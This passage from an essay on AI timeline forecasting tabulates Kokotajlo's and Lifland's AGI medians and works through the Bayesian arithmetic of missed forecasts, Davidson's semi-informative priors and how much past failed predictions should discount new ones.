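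Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030 over nine months, and by October he had moved it earlier again. That month Voss still wrote, incorrectly, that Kokotajlo had moved it from 2027 to 2034 in January.

The project has published both men's medians for AGI, by which it means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
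|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when progress seemed slower than in the scenario and Lifland found errors in their model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why they then moved the dates earlier. The time horizons of new models had kept to the faster trend, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. In November, both moved their dates earlier still because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

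A forecaster who follows the evidence should revise in both directions, so such revisions don't make the forecasts worthless, as critics sometimes suggest. A date that only ever moves later is more worrying. Good moved his date back by more years than had passed since his earlier forecast. Kokotajlo's median was 2030 in November 2020 and is no later now, so his expected wait has fallen from about ten years to a few at most. Lifland expected to wait 39 years in 2021, and his wait has since fallen by far more than the number of years that have passed. Both men's waits would have shortened like this if strong AI were close, but also if the two, who study much the same evidence, had been caught up in the same excitement.

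### What a missed date implies

A failed forecast has a consequence that surprises many people. Suppose that a forecaster gives strong AI an 80 percent chance of arriving within eight decades, at 10 percent a decade, and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. Three decades go by without it. They accounted for 30 of her 100 points, so 70 remain, of which 50 belong to the next five decades and 20 to "never". Her new probabilities are

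next decade: 10 ÷ 70 ≈ 14 percent
ever: 50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71 percent.

Three decades without strong AI have made her less confident that it will ever arrive, but more inclined to expect it in the coming decade. The same reasoning applies to someone looking for a letter that may be in a desk with eight drawers. After three empty drawers, the fourth is more likely to hold the letter than the first was, though it is also more likely that the letter isn't in the desk.

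The result depends on how she spread her probability across the decades. An optimist might have given the first six decades 40, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 percent, with the same 20 percent for "never". After three decades without strong AI, only 30 points remain. The chance for the next decade is then 5 ÷ 30, or 17 percent, less than half of what she gave the first one. The chance that strong AI ever arrives has fallen to 33 percent. By 1980 Simon had reason to lower his estimates in this way, and by much more than someone who had never shared his optimism.

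Tom Davidson worked out a more careful version in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), for Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability of AGI before considering how good AI is, using only how long people have been trying and how often comparable efforts succeed. The traditional starting point is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as a failed attempt, then after 70 failures the chance of AGI is 1 in 72 for the next year and about 12 percent for the next ten years.

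But with no failures yet, Laplace's rule gives the first attempt an even chance. Nobody should have thought AGI as likely as not to arrive in the first year of AI research. Davidson therefore let the first year's chance, *f*, be an input:

chance of success after *n* failures = 1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*)

To choose *f*, he looked at how often serious research fields have achieved their most ambitious goals, how rarely a technology transforms the world, and how long mathematicians take to prove well-known conjectures. He settled on about 1 in 300. After 70 years of failure, the estimate falls only to 1 in 370, which gives about a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years. The same 70 years would have lowered a high starting estimate much more.

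Counting each year as one attempt gives 2026 the same weight as 1957, although far more people now work on AI, with far more computing power. Davidson also measured attempts by growth in research effort and in computing power, which gave higher estimates. Combining several versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

He meant this as a starting point, to which a forecaster adds evidence about AI itself. If today's evidence is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds of 8 to 92 become 80 to 92, or a probability of 47 percent. Almost all the disagreement between the sceptics and the AI Futures Project is about how large that factor should be, which cannot be determined from the historical record.

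### When a poor record should outweigh a new argument

Past failures also bear on how far to trust the people who make such forecasts. Suppose that a researcher twice announces a breakthrough within ten years and is wrong both times. A listener had thought it equally likely that she had real insight, in which case 70 percent of her announcements would come true, or that she had none, in which case 20 percent would. Two failures in a row have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with insight and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without. The chance that she has insight falls from 50 percent to 0.09 ÷ 0.73, or 12 percent. Her third announcement then deserves

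0.12 × 0.7 + 0.88 × 0.2 = 26 percent,

where the first deserved 45.

The same reasoning applies to other people only as far as they share her methods. Simon admitted in his speech that successful programs of the kind he relied on were "still very few", and he had no measurements of how fast they were improving. Many of his colleagues assumed that a machine that mastered chess would have mastered the essence of human thought. By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was calling this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", which means treating success with a simple system as the first step to an intelligent one.

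Today's forecasters have measurements, so they can compare their predictions with events every few months. Progress has so far been only somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted, and its authors considered that scenario fast. Simon's failure is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI will keep getting better at the tasks researchers test it on, and on that question the measurements should count for more than the record from the 1960s.

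The old failed forecasts are more relevant to the final step, from doing well on tests to doing the whole job. Inferring from checkable coding tasks that AI will soon direct its own research is much like inferring intelligence from chess. For that step, the record should outweigh an extrapolation, but not direct observation of AI doing the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic is partly such an observation, so it is better evidence for the newer argument than a longer time horizon would be.

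A bad record is also a stronger reason for doubt when forecasters ignore specific objections. In 1965 Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser, who had expected the critique to be weak, judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly answered it, and often misrepresented it when they did. Today's forecasters answer their critics at length, but on some points, such as AI's inability to learn on the job, they answer that automated researchers will solve the problem. That answer is itself a prediction about AI progress, so the record of past predictions is a reason to treat it with caution.

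The record can't support very precise adjustments in either direction. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more, but many were too vague to score, and the facts needed to score others were hard to find. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable. A sensible forecaster leaves some room for being wrong altogether. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, a co-author of *AI 2027* keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly because intelligent people who have studied the subject expect AI to develop slowly.

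Anthropic's prominent forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 will be settled within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects it to be clearly false by the middle of that year. It also expected AI by then to make research engineers about twice as fast and to complete most tasks that take one of them a full working day. On METR's tests, models passed the working-day mark well before the end of 2026. If Anthropic misses its date, that will be a reason to discount its next forecast, but it will be much weaker evidence about whether strong AI will arrive by 2036, because a forecast can miss by a year or two and still be far closer than a forecast of the 2050s.
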